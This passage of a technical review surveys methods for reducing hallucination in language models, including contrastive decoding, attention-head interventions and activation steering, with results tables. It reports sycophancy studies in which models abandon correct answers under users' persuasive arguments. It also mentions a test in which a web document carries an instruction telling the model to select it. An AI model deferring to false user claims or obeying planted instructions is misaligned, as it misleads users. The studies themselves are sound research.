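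Chuang and colleagues write that DoLa consistently improved truthfulness, but by their own figures it did not do so for the 33B model. In the other three sizes, false answers fell by 11.7 points (7B), 10.0 points (13B) and 4.1 points (65B). They also tried contrasting the 33B model with the 7B model, which raised truthfulness to 81.5%, but the model declined to comment 62.7% of the time. The researchers suspect that the smaller model was worse at following the instruction about declining, so subtracting its predictions made the larger model more likely to decline. The contrast amplifies whatever the reference prediction lacks, whether that is a useful ability or an error.

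Lowering the score of "I have no comment" by a fixed amount, and changing nothing else, would show how much of DoLa's gain came from fewer refusals. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) applies this kind of control to models that answer questions about images. Earlier work had argued that the gains of contrastive decoding on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, were misleading. The new study replaces the contrast with one constant for all 9,000 questions. If a constant does equally well, the contrast has only shifted the balance between "yes" and "no", without distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

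DoLa could in principle help with false premises. In LLaMA-7B, the researchers found that predictions of words copied from the question settle by the middle layers, while predictions of names and dates the model must recall keep changing until the last layers. If "1920" behaves like a copied word and "1921" like a recalled one, DoLa's contrast between layers favours "1921". But Huang warns that a token can also gain probability across layers because the model is growing more confident in a mistake. The original paper tested no cues, and only later work, such as the task-framing experiment of Chen and colleagues, tested false premises.

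### The model and a version made to hallucinate

A third approach is to train a model to be the bad reference. In *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (2025), Zhang, Cui and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model on false statements, many of which ChatGPT made by altering true ones. They then subtract the copy's log probabilities from the original's, again only for plausible tokens. The copy should keep the original's grammar and general ability, so the difference between the two should mainly reflect the added falsehoods.

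They tested this on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, where the model scores if it rates the best answer highest. With a copy trained on 10,000 false question-and-answer pairs, Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 37.6% to 46.3%. A prompt telling the model to fabricate, which requires no training, brought it only to 37.9%. With 1,000 training pairs the score was 39.1%, so most of the benefit depended on a large set. The same 7B copy also worked as a reference for larger models, and the gain grew from 8.7 points in the 7B model to 10.7 in the 13B and 13.3 in the 70B. (The paper prints 9.7 for the 13B, a subtraction error.)

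The gain was much smaller in free text, which is harder than choosing among listed answers. In biographies written by the 7B model, the share of correct facts rose from 63.8% to 66.3%, while the share of requests it responded to fell slightly, from 37.5% to 36.1%. Fine-tuning directly on true biographies lowered the share of correct facts to 28.7%, because the model learned to write about almost everyone, including people it had no information about.

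Later variants create the weak version without training on falsehoods. *HICD* (2025) induces errors by spreading out the model's attention. *Knowledge Injection Exists in MoE?* (2026) applies to models that divide their computation among many small networks, or "experts", and contrasts a more reliable group of experts with less reliable ones. For the Einstein question, a copy trained to accept false premises would be a natural weak version to contrast with the original model, but Zhang, Cui and colleagues used general falsehoods and general tests.

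### Cues tested and extra computation

| Method | Tests on a specific cue in the original work | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | Familiar sayings, and passages that conflict with memory | A second prediction for every token |
| CoDA | The same two, and rare conditions overshadowed by common ones | A search through masked prompts, then a second prediction for every token |
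| DoLa | None | 1% to 8% more time per token |
| Induced hallucination | None | Fine-tuning a copy, then a second prediction for every token; about 1.6 times the delay |

The extra computation CoDA needs depends on the prompt. With 20 tokens to mask, the search takes up to 20 extra model runs before the answer begins. For induced hallucination, the paper reports in one place that the two models can run side by side without loss of speed and in another that the delay increases 1.6-fold. The 1.6-fold figure is safer for planning, and running both models at once would still take more hardware.

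None of the four original papers pairs a false premise with a true one, so none shows whether its contrast would over-correct.

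## Experiments that restrict attention to the cue

Contrastive decoding corrects the final scores, after the cue has influenced every layer. Researchers have also tried intervening earlier, in the attention heads, by switching off selected heads, stopping them from attending to certain words, or changing how strongly they attend to those words.

Comparing models with and without attention gives a rough idea of how much attention contributes. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared Pythia models with Mamba models, which have no attention heads and instead keep a running summary of the text. Each pair of models had the same training data, tokenizer and size. When the prompt contained a planted false statement, Pythia repeated it more often than Mamba in every pair from 410 million parameters up. At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia did so for 650 of 666 items and Mamba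 for 566. Attention therefore makes a model more likely to copy a falsehood, but Mamba still copied 85% of them without it.

### Locating the heads that respond to a false premise

FAITH, the method that Yuan and colleagues developed for false premises, switches off a few heads at the false words. To find these heads, the researchers follow each question with a fill-in-the-blank sentence that asks for the true fact. They then measure the influence of each head in three runs:

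1. In the clean run, the model processes the original question ("Why did Einstein receive the 1920 prize?"), and the program stores the output of every head.
2. In the masked run, "XX" replaces the false words, and the program again stores the outputs.
3. In the last run, the model processes the original question again, but one head gets its output from the masked run. The program freezes all other heads at their values from the clean run.

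The head's influence is

$$E_h = \ell_3(o) - \ell_1(o)$$

where $\ell_1(o)$ and $\ell_3(o)$ are the logits of the true answer in the clean run and the last run. Suppose, with invented figures, that the logit for 1921 rises from 6.0 to 6.8 when one head no longer responds to "1920". That head has an influence of 0.8, which means that it was holding down the score of the true year. Because the other heads are frozen, the measure leaves out any harm that a head does by way of later heads. It also tests heads one at a time, since the number of possible combinations is enormous.

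The program selects the heads whose influence most often exceeds a threshold. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the influential heads are mainly in the first 16 of the 32 layers. When the model answers a question, FAITH computes the attention output at position $i$ as

$$a_{l,i} = \sum_h g_{h,i}\, o_{h,i}$$

where $o_{h,i}$ is the normal output of head $h$, and $g_{h,i}$ is 0 if the program selected that head and position $i$ belongs to the false words. Otherwise $g_{h,i}$ is 1. Later words can still attend to "1920", but the vector they find there lacks the contributions of the selected heads.

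Yuan and colleagues examined two of these heads and found that they attend mostly to neighbouring words. They conclude that such heads fail to connect the false date with the subject of the question. A simpler possible explanation is that these heads help to join digits into a year, since Llama-2 splits numbers into single digits, such as "1", "9", "2" and "0". Switching them off would then make the model represent any date less clearly, whether true or false.

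### Results in two model sizes

The tests used questions that gave a false release year for a film (Movie) or a false prize for a person (Prize), each in four phrasings. An answer counts as correct if it contains the true year or prize. The table gives accuracy in percent for the two Llama-2 chat models. ITI and RepE are forms of activation steering.

| | Movie, 7B | Movie, 13B | Prize, 7B | Prize, 13B |
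|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 46.5 | 24.3 | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| ITI | 39.8 | 37.5 | 23.2 | 5.8 |
| RepE | 44.7 | 33.6 | 20.9 | 23.6 |
| DoLa | 51.5 | 30.2 | 20.7 | 11.5 |
| FAITH | 77.7 | 59.0 | 38.6 | 24.3 |
| Gain from FAITH, in points | 31.2 | 34.7 | 24.3 | 19.6 |
| Share of errors that FAITH removed | 58 | 46 | 28 | 21 |

FAITH did best in every column, although RepE nearly matched it on Prize questions in the 13B model. Even with FAITH, both models failed on most Prize questions.

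Yuan and colleagues conclude that FAITH is more effective in smaller models. They cite its lead over the second-best method on Prize questions, which they report as 17.72 points in the 7B model and 0.71 in the 13B. The first figure is the lead over RepE, but ITI came second in the 7B model, so the correct lead is 15.4 points. The lead also depends on how well the other method does, and RepE improved the 13B model by 18.9 points but the 7B by only 6.5.

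Comparing FAITH with no remedy gives a less clear answer. On Prize questions, the 7B model gained more by both measures in the table. On Movie questions, the 13B model gained more points, but it started with far more errors, so FAITH removed a smaller share of them. The gain in points matters more for reducing wrong answers, while the share of errors removed better indicates how completely the method blocks the cue.

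The comparison between model sizes is also poorly controlled. Each model had its own test questions, based on facts it had given correctly when asked directly. The 13B model answered correctly for 457 prizes and the 7B for only 237, so the 13B model's test probably included more obscure facts. FAITH switched off 5 heads in the 7B model, compared with 15 (Movie) or 20 (Prize) in the 13B.

The scoring may exaggerate the problem in the larger model too. Three of the four film phrasings ask what the film is about or who its main characters are. The untreated 13B model mentioned the true year in 42.1% of its answers to one of these, but only 2.3% and 0.8% of its answers to the other two. A reply that lists the right characters but omits the year would fail the test even though it contains no false statement.

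### Whether the same heads work on other questions

In the 7B model, heads located with Prize questions worked almost as well on films as heads located with film questions. Accuracy was between 76.6% and 77.4%, depending on the Prize phrasing used in the search, compared with 46.2% for random heads. The benefit therefore doesn't come from fitting the heads to the test questions. Some of these searches gave identical results on all four film phrasings, so they probably found the same five heads.

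The 13B model was much less consistent. Heads located with the four Prize phrasings gave accuracies of 38.2%, 40.3%, 42.8% and 63.0% on films. On the two phrasings where the untreated model had scored lowest, one set of heads left accuracy below 3%, while another raised it to 51.3% and 42.4%. That second set did better than the heads located with the same film questions, which reached 49.7% and 23.8%. The search therefore doesn't reliably find the best heads in the larger model. Perhaps the effect is spread across more heads there, which a search that tests one head at a time can't detect.

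FAITH also needs someone to mark the false words in advance. Anyone who knows which words are false could delete them, so accuracy on the masked questions would be a natural comparison. The paper doesn't report it. Yuan and colleagues suggest predicting hallucinations from the model's uncertainty, without consulting an outside source. However, their best measure of uncertainty requires the true answer, because it sorts the model's sampled answers into correct and incorrect ones.

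A practical version could switch off the heads at every date or name in a prompt. This would also affect true premises, but the study includes no questions with true premises.

### What happens when the prompt is true

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did test true statements, but with a different intervention and in two older models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and Pythia-6.9B. A typical prompt contains the statement that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, followed by the same sentence without its last word. The model can either copy "Indonesian" or recall "English".

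Some heads in these models favour the true answer. Francesco Ortu and colleagues earlier called them factual recall heads and proposed that they suppress false words. Campregher and colleagues multiplied the attention that these heads give to the false word by a factor $\alpha$. These heads lower the score of the word they attend to, so increasing their attention has the same aim as switching heads off. In GPT-2, the share of true answers rose from 4.1% to 50.3% with $\alpha = 5$ and to 52.7% with $\alpha = 10$. It fell to 0.7% with $\alpha = 100$, because such a large change made the model produce mostly unrelated words.

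The researchers then put the true statement in the prompt, so that copying gave the right answer. Strengthening the heads lowered GPT-2's accuracy to below 90% with $\alpha = 5$ and below 70% with $\alpha = 10$. Pythia also fell below 70% with $\alpha = 10$, mostly continuing with words like "the" or "also". Strengthening the heads should have made little difference if they suppressed only falsehoods, so they apparently suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true.

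Whether the intervention helps overall therefore depends on how many prompts contain falsehoods. Assume that GPT-2 is almost always right when it can copy a true statement. With $\alpha = 10$, it gains 48.6 points on false statements and loses at least 30 on true ones. If $p$ is the share of prompts with a false statement, the intervention breaks even when

$$48.6\,p = 30\,(1-p)$$

which gives $p \approx 0.38$. With $\alpha = 5$ the break-even share is about 0.18. Yuan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 25% of questions on the discussion site Reddit contain false premises. At that rate, the stronger setting would do more harm than good, while the weaker one might help slightly. These figures come from a very small model and an artificial task, but the same calculation would be useful for FAITH if someone measured its effect on true premises.

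Much of GPT-2's improvement also came from copying a different word. In 62% of its prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer, as "Honda Civic" contains the name of its maker. With $\alpha = 10$, the model gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but 23% of the others. The difference was much smaller in Pythia, where the intervention raised accuracy from about 30% to about 40% on prompts whose subject's name did not contain the answer.

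The heads' effects also varied by subject. One head in Pythia favoured the false word in questions about places and the true word in questions about languages. On average it had almost no effect, so a search that averaged over all questions would miss it. This specialisation was stronger in Pythia than in GPT-2, but Campregher and colleagues caution that confirming that model size caused this difference would require testing several sizes of one model family. Their results give reason to doubt that heads found using examples about films and prizes would work equally well on other subjects, such as geography.

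### Blocking late attention in negated questions

For negation, the harmful heads are in later layers. *How Language Models Process Negation* used 162 questions in four phrasings each, giving 648 matched pairs of prompts. In one pair, one prompt asks for an animal that is not an amphibian, and the other asks for one that is. For each prompt, the researchers compared the logits of two one-word answers, such as "dog" and "frog". They tested six base models, not trained to follow instructions, with about 7 billion parameters each.

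The models preferred the right word on 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones. (The figures given earlier for this study are slightly higher because they average over several acceptable answers.) Yet in at least 95% of the pairs, adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction. For example, "frog" might lead "dog" by 4 points without the negation and by 1 point with it, so the model would still prefer the wrong word on the negated prompt.

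The researchers traced this effect through Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Attention heads first copy information about "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier can tell with almost perfect accuracy from the vector at that word whether the prompt contains a negation. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *SymLoc* that models begin to mishandle negation in layers 2 to 4.

Heads in the middle layers then carry a combined meaning to the end of the prompt. For "not gas", they raise the score of "solid", and for "not in Asia", the score of "America". In more than 80% of examples, the ten words these heads promoted most included related words of this kind. But in slightly later layers, other heads raise the score of words associated with the negated term, such as "frog" for "amphibian". In Llama, heads around layer 14 help with negation and heads around layer 17 interfere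 with it.

The remedy, Attention Sink, lets the final position attend only to itself and the first token, which marks the beginning of the text, from a chosen layer onwards. Models already give these two positions 64–80% of their attention at the end of these prompts, so the change is less drastic than it sounds. It is less selective than FAITH because it blocks every other word in the prompt. It can work because the information about the negation has already reached the final position by that layer.

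| Model | Positive prompts | Negated prompts | Negated, with Attention Sink | First blocked layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 |

*(Accuracy in percent)*

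Accuracy rose in all six models, but the researchers tried every layer and reported the one that did best on the test prompts. Selecting the layer this way makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new questions. It can't fully explain gains of 15 to 21 points, but the gains of about 8 points in the two Qwen models are less certain, especially since the 648 pairs contain only 162 different questions.

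At the layer that worked best for negation, accuracy on positive prompts stayed close to its usual value in all six models, although the paper shows this only in charts. The models still ranked the wrong word above the right one in about a third of the negated prompts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The study measures a choice between two given words and intervenes only at the end of the prompt. In a longer answer, each new word depends on the prompt and on what the model has already written, so blocking most attention throughout could easily make the text incoherent. All six models are about the same size, and the appendix doesn't test the effect of model size, so nobody knows yet whether the same block would help a 1B or a 70B model.

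### Redirecting attention after a persuasive argument

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied prompts in which the user argues for a wrong answer. They paired each of 489 multiple-choice questions with nine arguments for the same wrong option. The arguments appealed to logic, credibility or emotion. The matched clean prompt had a neutral sentence in place of the argument. A system message in both versions told the model to put accuracy above agreement with the user. Even so, the arguments turned 34% of right answers into wrong ones in Gemma 3 12B, 47% in Llama 3 8B, 54% in Qwen3 4B and 63% in OLMo 2 7B. They didn't test the models without the system message, so these figures don't show whether it helped.

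To locate the cause, the researchers ran the persuasive prompt while replacing the output of one attention head at a time with its output from the clean prompt. They analyzed only cases where the argument had clearly changed the answer. One head stood out in three of the models, and two did in Qwen. In Llama, restoring the output of one head in layer 17 raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 47.3 percentage points. Restoring only that head's attention weights, without changing the information available for it to copy, raised the probability by 42.1 points.

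The head therefore seems to copy whichever option it attends to, and the argument changes where it attends. If the argument promotes Nigeria, heads in earlier layers respond to that word and alter the vectors of the answer options. The copying head then attends to the option "Nigeria" and copies it, even though the model could still have the right answer available in the list.

Based on this finding, Sun and colleagues trained a small correction to the way the copying heads choose where to attend. A head compares the current position with a "key", a vector that it computes from each earlier token. The correction changes the key for a token with activation $x$ from $W_K x$ to

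$$W_K x + B(A^\top x)$$

Here $W_K$ is the head's original matrix, and $A$ and $B$ are small matrices that together respond to only two features of the activation. Training pushes the head to attend to the right option under persuasion and to its usual choice otherwise. Unlike FAITH, the corrected model doesn't need anyone to mark the false words, but training it requires questions with known answers.

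On held-out prompts, the correction raised accuracy under persuasion by 12.3 to 41.3 points, depending on the model. It preserved 95–96% of the correct decisions on clean prompts. Applying the same training to random heads in the same layers had almost no effect, so the improvement depended on which heads were trained.

The side effects were larger in a second task, in which the models chose the best of four web documents, one of which contained an instruction to select it. The correction reduced choices of the manipulated document by 29 to 47 points. However, it also left the models with only 68–82% of their original choices when no document was manipulated.

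All the arguments in the main test support a wrong option, so a model that learned to disregard whatever the user argued for would do just as well as one that weighed the evidence. A test could distinguish the two by including arguments for the right option on questions the model first gets wrong.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They found a tiny set of weights that makes open models defer to a user's false belief, and set those weights to zero. The models deferred less and kept most of their general ability, but they also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. Apparently, the same parts of a model help it accept both good and bad information from the prompt.

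A remedy designed for one form of disagreement may also fail on another. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that largely different heads respond when users name a wrong answer than when they only say "I don't think that's right", with an overlap of 4 in 10. The heads that respond to general doubt lower the score of the model's original answer without promoting a particular alternative. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also links reversed answers to middle-layer heads that attend more to the user's objection just before the second answer, although it treats these attention patterns as correlations.

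Sun and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, where an attention head can copy the right answer from the prompt. If the user asks about Einstein's prize without listing possible answers, the model has to retrieve 1921 from its weights, and redirecting attention within the prompt may be much less useful.

### Reducing attention to a belief

Models can also pay too much attention to a false claim when the user doesn't want it checked. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even if X is false. Models often answer no because they judge whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. This error is related to hallucination, since the model misstates what the user just said, but its cause is nearly the reverse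 of what causes false-premise errors, because here the model checks a claim it should have left alone.

The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 500 true and 500 false claims, each presented with 18 expressions of belief. The difference in accuracy between true and false claims depended strongly on the expression. With "I vaguely remember", the models' average accuracy was 50 points lower on false claims than on true ones. With "I believe", it was 28 points lower, and with "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher. In the five largest models, raising the user's stated confidence from 80% to 100% lowered accuracy on false claims by 18 to 48 points.

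When the models explained their reasoning, they checked the facts in 43% of a sample of explanations. On false claims, the explanations with fact-checking led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added one of three instructions to the prompt. The next table shows the ten models' average accuracy on false claims, in percent.

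| Expression | No instruction | Must check facts | May check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

Part of the improvement probably comes from making the question clearer, since all three instructions state that it is about the user's belief. Even the instruction that leaves fact-checking optional raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.8% in the first row. The much larger difference between requiring and forbidding fact-checking must come from the rest of the instruction, which supports the researchers' explanation.

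However, the right answer to every question in the test is yes. A model that always answered yes would score 100%, and the instruction could have made models more likely to say yes. The researchers changed the order of the options, which rules out a preference for the letter A but not for the word "yes". Adding prompts such as "I believe that X. Do I doubt that X?", where the right answer is no, would show whether the models were just favoring "yes".

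Nguyen and Salim then looked for the same problem in the models' attention. At the last token of the prompt, every model gave a larger share of its attention to false claims when it went on to answer wrongly. The difference was statistically significant in nine of the ten models, both before and after adjusting for the length of the claim.

They tested whether this attention caused the errors by adding a negative number $\alpha$ to the raw attention scores between the words of the answer and the words of the claim. A value of $-2$ multiplies the claim's weight by $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. They chose the value for each model using 50 questions of each type and tested it on 450 others, which is safer than choosing and testing on the same prompts. But the change begins only with the first word of the answer, so it doesn't affect the attention they had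 measured at the end of the prompt.

In the table below, the two instruction columns give accuracy on false claims with "believe", and the two attention columns give average accuracy across true and false claims.

| Model | No instruction | Must not check facts | Normal attention | Reduced attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25 | 66 | 40.1 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 | 92 | 73.9 | 82.4 |
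| Llama 3.3 70B | 93 | 100 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79 | 97 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 91 | 100 | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97 | 100 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 28 | 90 | 57.7 | 57.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 35 | 87 | 63.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 85 | 100 | 88.1 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 33 | 96 | 64.7 | 64.4 |

Reducing attention clearly helped only Llama 3.1 8B. On false claims alone, its accuracy rose from 59% to 71%. The researchers also asked the model whether each claim was true, and its average accuracy fell only slightly, from 80.7% to 79.6%, so the improvement did not come just from answering yes more often. Llama 3.2 3B got worse on both tasks. The other eight models' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

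The largest Llama and Gemma models had few errors left to correct, so their small gains are weak evidence of whether the method works at that size. Three of the Qwen models started between 58% and 65%, so they had room to improve, but their scores barely changed. The instruction, by contrast, raised accuracy on false claims in all ten models, and by 52 to 63 points in those three.

However, an instruction not to check facts would be a poor default. Nguyen and Salim warn that it could also suppress legitimate corrections, and the routine tasks that Chen and colleagues studied contain false claims that a model should correct. An assistant that receives both kinds of prompt would have to tell whether the user is asking about a fact or about their own belief, and neither the instruction nor the change in attention makes that distinction.

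## Activation steering experiments

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations. It finds this vector by comparing examples, so it doesn't need anyone to mark the misleading words in a prompt, as FAITH does. However, the basic method adds the same vector for every answer, whether or not the question contains a cue.

### Making and using a steering vector

The basic procedure has five steps.

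1. Collect texts that differ in one property, such as questions followed by a true answer and the same questions followed by a false one.
2. Run the model on each text and record its activation at one layer, usually at the last token or averaged over all tokens.
3. Average the activations for each group and subtract: $v = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$.
4. Try several layers and several strengths $\alpha$ on validation questions, and keep the combination that helps most for the least damage.
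5. On new questions, replace the activation $h$ at that layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation has only two components. The first measures how strongly the model draws on stored facts, and the second measures how strongly it draws on the prompt. Two true answers have activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), with a mean of (5, 2). Two false ones have (1, 2) and (3, 4), with a mean of (2, 3). The steering vector is the true mean minus the false mean, or (3, −1).

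For the question about Einstein's 1920 prize, the activation is (2, 3). If the logit of 1921 equals the first component and the logit of 1920 equals the second, the model gives 1920 a probability of 73% and 1921 a probability of 27%. Steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ moves the activation to (3.5, 2.5), which raises the probability of 1921 to 73%. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the two years would be equally likely. At $\alpha = 5$, the activation would be (17, −2), far from anything the later layers normally receive, and the text might become incoherent.

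The vector makes the model rely more on its memory and less on the prompt. It contains no information about Einstein, so it would work equally well for a false date in a question about the moon landing. Like contrastive decoding, it would make answers worse whenever the prompt was the better source.

The effect of steering also depends on which token positions are changed. As Huang explains, changing the activation at the last token of the prompt directly affects the first word of the answer. It affects later words only if they depend on information that the change has altered. Adding the vector at each new token continues the steering throughout the answer, while adding it to the whole prompt changes the information that every later word can copy.

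### ITI, contrastive activation addition and RepE

Inference-time intervention (ITI), which Kenneth Li, Oam Patel and colleagues introduced in 2023, steers individual attention heads. For each head, the researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's output. They then steer the heads with the most accurate probes. The steering direction for each head can be the difference between its average outputs for true and false answers.

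In LLaMA-7B, ITI raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%, according to figures Huang quotes. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text. Cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token, rose from 2.16 to 2.41. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token fell from 11.5% to 9.0%.

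This result is dated, and ITI has been less reliable in newer models. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA. ITI raised it from 45.5% to 50.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct but lowered it from 48.4% to 47.9% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) steers the residual stream instead of selected attention heads. It pairs each question with a desired and an undesired answer, and averages the differences in activation over many pairs. Anything the two answers share, such as the topic, cancels out. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites an evaluation in which CAA was less effective under stricter tests than earlier reports had suggested.

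Representation engineering (RepE) is a broader approach that separates finding a concept in the activations from using it to control the model. Its best-known version compares activations under different prompts and takes the direction along which the differences vary most, rather than the average difference. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, inference-time intervention (ITI) and RepE gave mixed results on prompts with false premises.

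### Steering errors made with and without the knowledge

A fixed vector can't supply a missing fact, so Simhi and colleagues used steering to check whether they had correctly separated hallucination despite knowledge from errors caused by missing knowledge.

The researchers tested Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on trivia questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They computed separate steering vectors for hallucinations where the model knew the answer and those where it didn't. Each experiment used up to 1,000 hallucinations of one kind and a similar number of correct answers, with 70% for computing the vectors, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Following ITI, they steered the 48 attention heads that best separated hallucinations from correct answers, with $\alpha = 5$.

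The table shows the range across the four styles of prompt, in percent. The last column refers to the vector for errors despite knowledge.

| Model and questions | Errors despite knowledge corrected | Errors from missing knowledge corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 18.1–21.2 | 4.7–6.6 | 1.0–2.9 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 13.4–16.8 | 4.7–7.5 | 1.7–4.5 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 13.6–18.5 | 6.2–7.4 | 1.5–2.6 |
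| Gemma, Natural Questions | 7.3–13.4 | 3.9–6.9 | 2.5–5.6 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 11.2–19.0 | 2.2–5.4 | 3.9–6.7 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 12.9–23.2 | 4.0–6.0 | 1.5–4.1 |

In all 24 comparisons, steering corrected a larger share of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer than of the errors attributed to missing knowledge, as the researchers predicted. The few corrections in the second group may involve facts that the model had stored but failed to produce in six attempts.

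The direction of the vector may not explain the whole difference. When a model knows the answer, the right words probably rank just below the wrong ones, so almost any disturbance could bring some of them to the top. In Chen and colleagues' task-framing experiment, even a random vector corrected some errors. Steering both kinds of error with random vectors would show how much of the difference comes from disturbance alone.

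Even when steering spoils only a small share of correct answers, it can also add more errors than it removes, because correct answers are far more common than errors. Out of every 1,000 TriviaQA questions that Llama knows, asked with natural-sounding prompts, the model gets about 52 wrong and 948 right without steering. Steering corrects 15.8% of the errors, or about 8 answers, but spoils 3.0% of the correct ones, or about 29, which leaves about 21 more errors than before.

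More generally, let $e$ be the share of errors without steering, $r$ the share of those errors that steering repairs, and $b$ the share of correct answers that it spoils. Steering helps only if

$$e > \frac{b}{r+b}$$

For this example, the threshold is 16%, three times Llama's actual error rate. Combining the published rates in the same way gives a net loss in 23 of the 24 cases, although a few lose only two or three answers per thousand. The exception is Mistral on Natural Questions with prompts that demand accuracy. The calculation excludes questions the model can't answer, for which the researchers used a different vector. They were testing their categories, not proposing a product, but anyone who wants to use steering as a remedy needs this figure.

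### The choice of component and strength

Simhi and colleagues chose the 48 heads and the strength of 5 after a small search with Llama on Natural Questions. For the other components, they steered the five layers where a classifier best separated hallucinations from correct answers.

| Component | Strength | Errors despite knowledge corrected (%) | Correct answers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 5 or 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
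| Feed-forward layers | 5 | 32.1 | 84.5 |
| Feed-forward layers | 10 | 13.1 | 29.8 |
| Attention layers | 5 | 15.5 | 92.9 |
| Attention layers | 10 | 17.9 | 82.1 |
| Selected heads | 5 | 13.1 | 97.6 |
| Selected heads | 10 | 28.6 | 89.6 |

The paper's claim that steering can correct up to 33% of the errors a model makes despite knowing the answer is based on the second row. This figure is consistent with 27 corrections out of 84 validation examples, from a single random split. The same setting also made 15.5% of the correct answers wrong. No setting in this search corrected more than 3.6% of the errors from missing knowledge.

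In the first row, a steering strength that was mild in selected heads left the model with no correct answers when applied to the residual stream. A published strength therefore means little without the component and layers it applies to.

### Whether the errors share a common pattern

One vector could correct errors caused by many wordings only if the model's activations are similar across those errors. Simhi and colleagues provide some evidence that they are. They trained probes on Llama's activations under one style of prompt, then used them to detect hallucinations under another. The probes' accuracy was within five percentage points of what probes trained on the second style achieved.

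The errors themselves overlapped much less. Within the same model, 29–47% of the errors made under either of two prompt styles occurred under both. Between models, the figure was only 9–16%, even on questions both models could answer. Probes may transfer because they pick up a general sign of error, but the researchers did not test whether a steering vector from one style corrects errors under another.

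A check based on the model's confidence would also miss many of these errors. Models were highly certain in 9–43% of the cases where they hallucinated despite knowing the answer, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. Methods that decline to answer when certainty is low did poorly on these high-certainty cases. Probes that read the activations did better, especially after the researchers raised the share of such cases in the training data to 65%. The activations therefore contain some information about errors that the output probabilities lack, which is one reason to intervene on the activations.

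### A truth direction after false sentences

False sentences earlier in a prompt can also lower the probability of a correct answer. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B unfinished sentences about the languages people speak, preceded by either true or false sentences of the same kind. Two false sentences reduced the probability of the correct language by a factor of 4.55 compared with two true ones.

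The researchers suggest that models learn this behaviour because false statements tend to occur together in training text. They test the idea in a model with a single layer. Each training example contains two facts, such as the capital of one country and the capital of another. With probability $\rho$ both are correct, and otherwise random answers replace both. A model that notices an error in the first fact can stop expecting a correct second one. With many possible answers, this lowers its average loss on the second answer by

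$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log \rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

The saving is greatest, at 1 bit, when half the examples are true. It falls to 0.08 bits when 99% are true, but a small model trained on such data still learned to separate true examples from false ones. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches and began to encode truth after about 7,500.

The one-layer model shows how a network could do this. When it processes a country and a capital, it adds a vector for the capital it predicted to its activation and subtracts a vector for the capital in the text. If the two capitals match, these vectors largely cancel, leaving a shorter activation. The model then rescales every activation to the same length. After a true statement, this enlarges whatever remains, including the prediction of the next fact, so the model assigns a higher probability to the answer it has memorized.

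The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a set of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But this label marks events described as not having happened, so it would apply to the resignation in "The minister did not resign", even though that sentence may be true.

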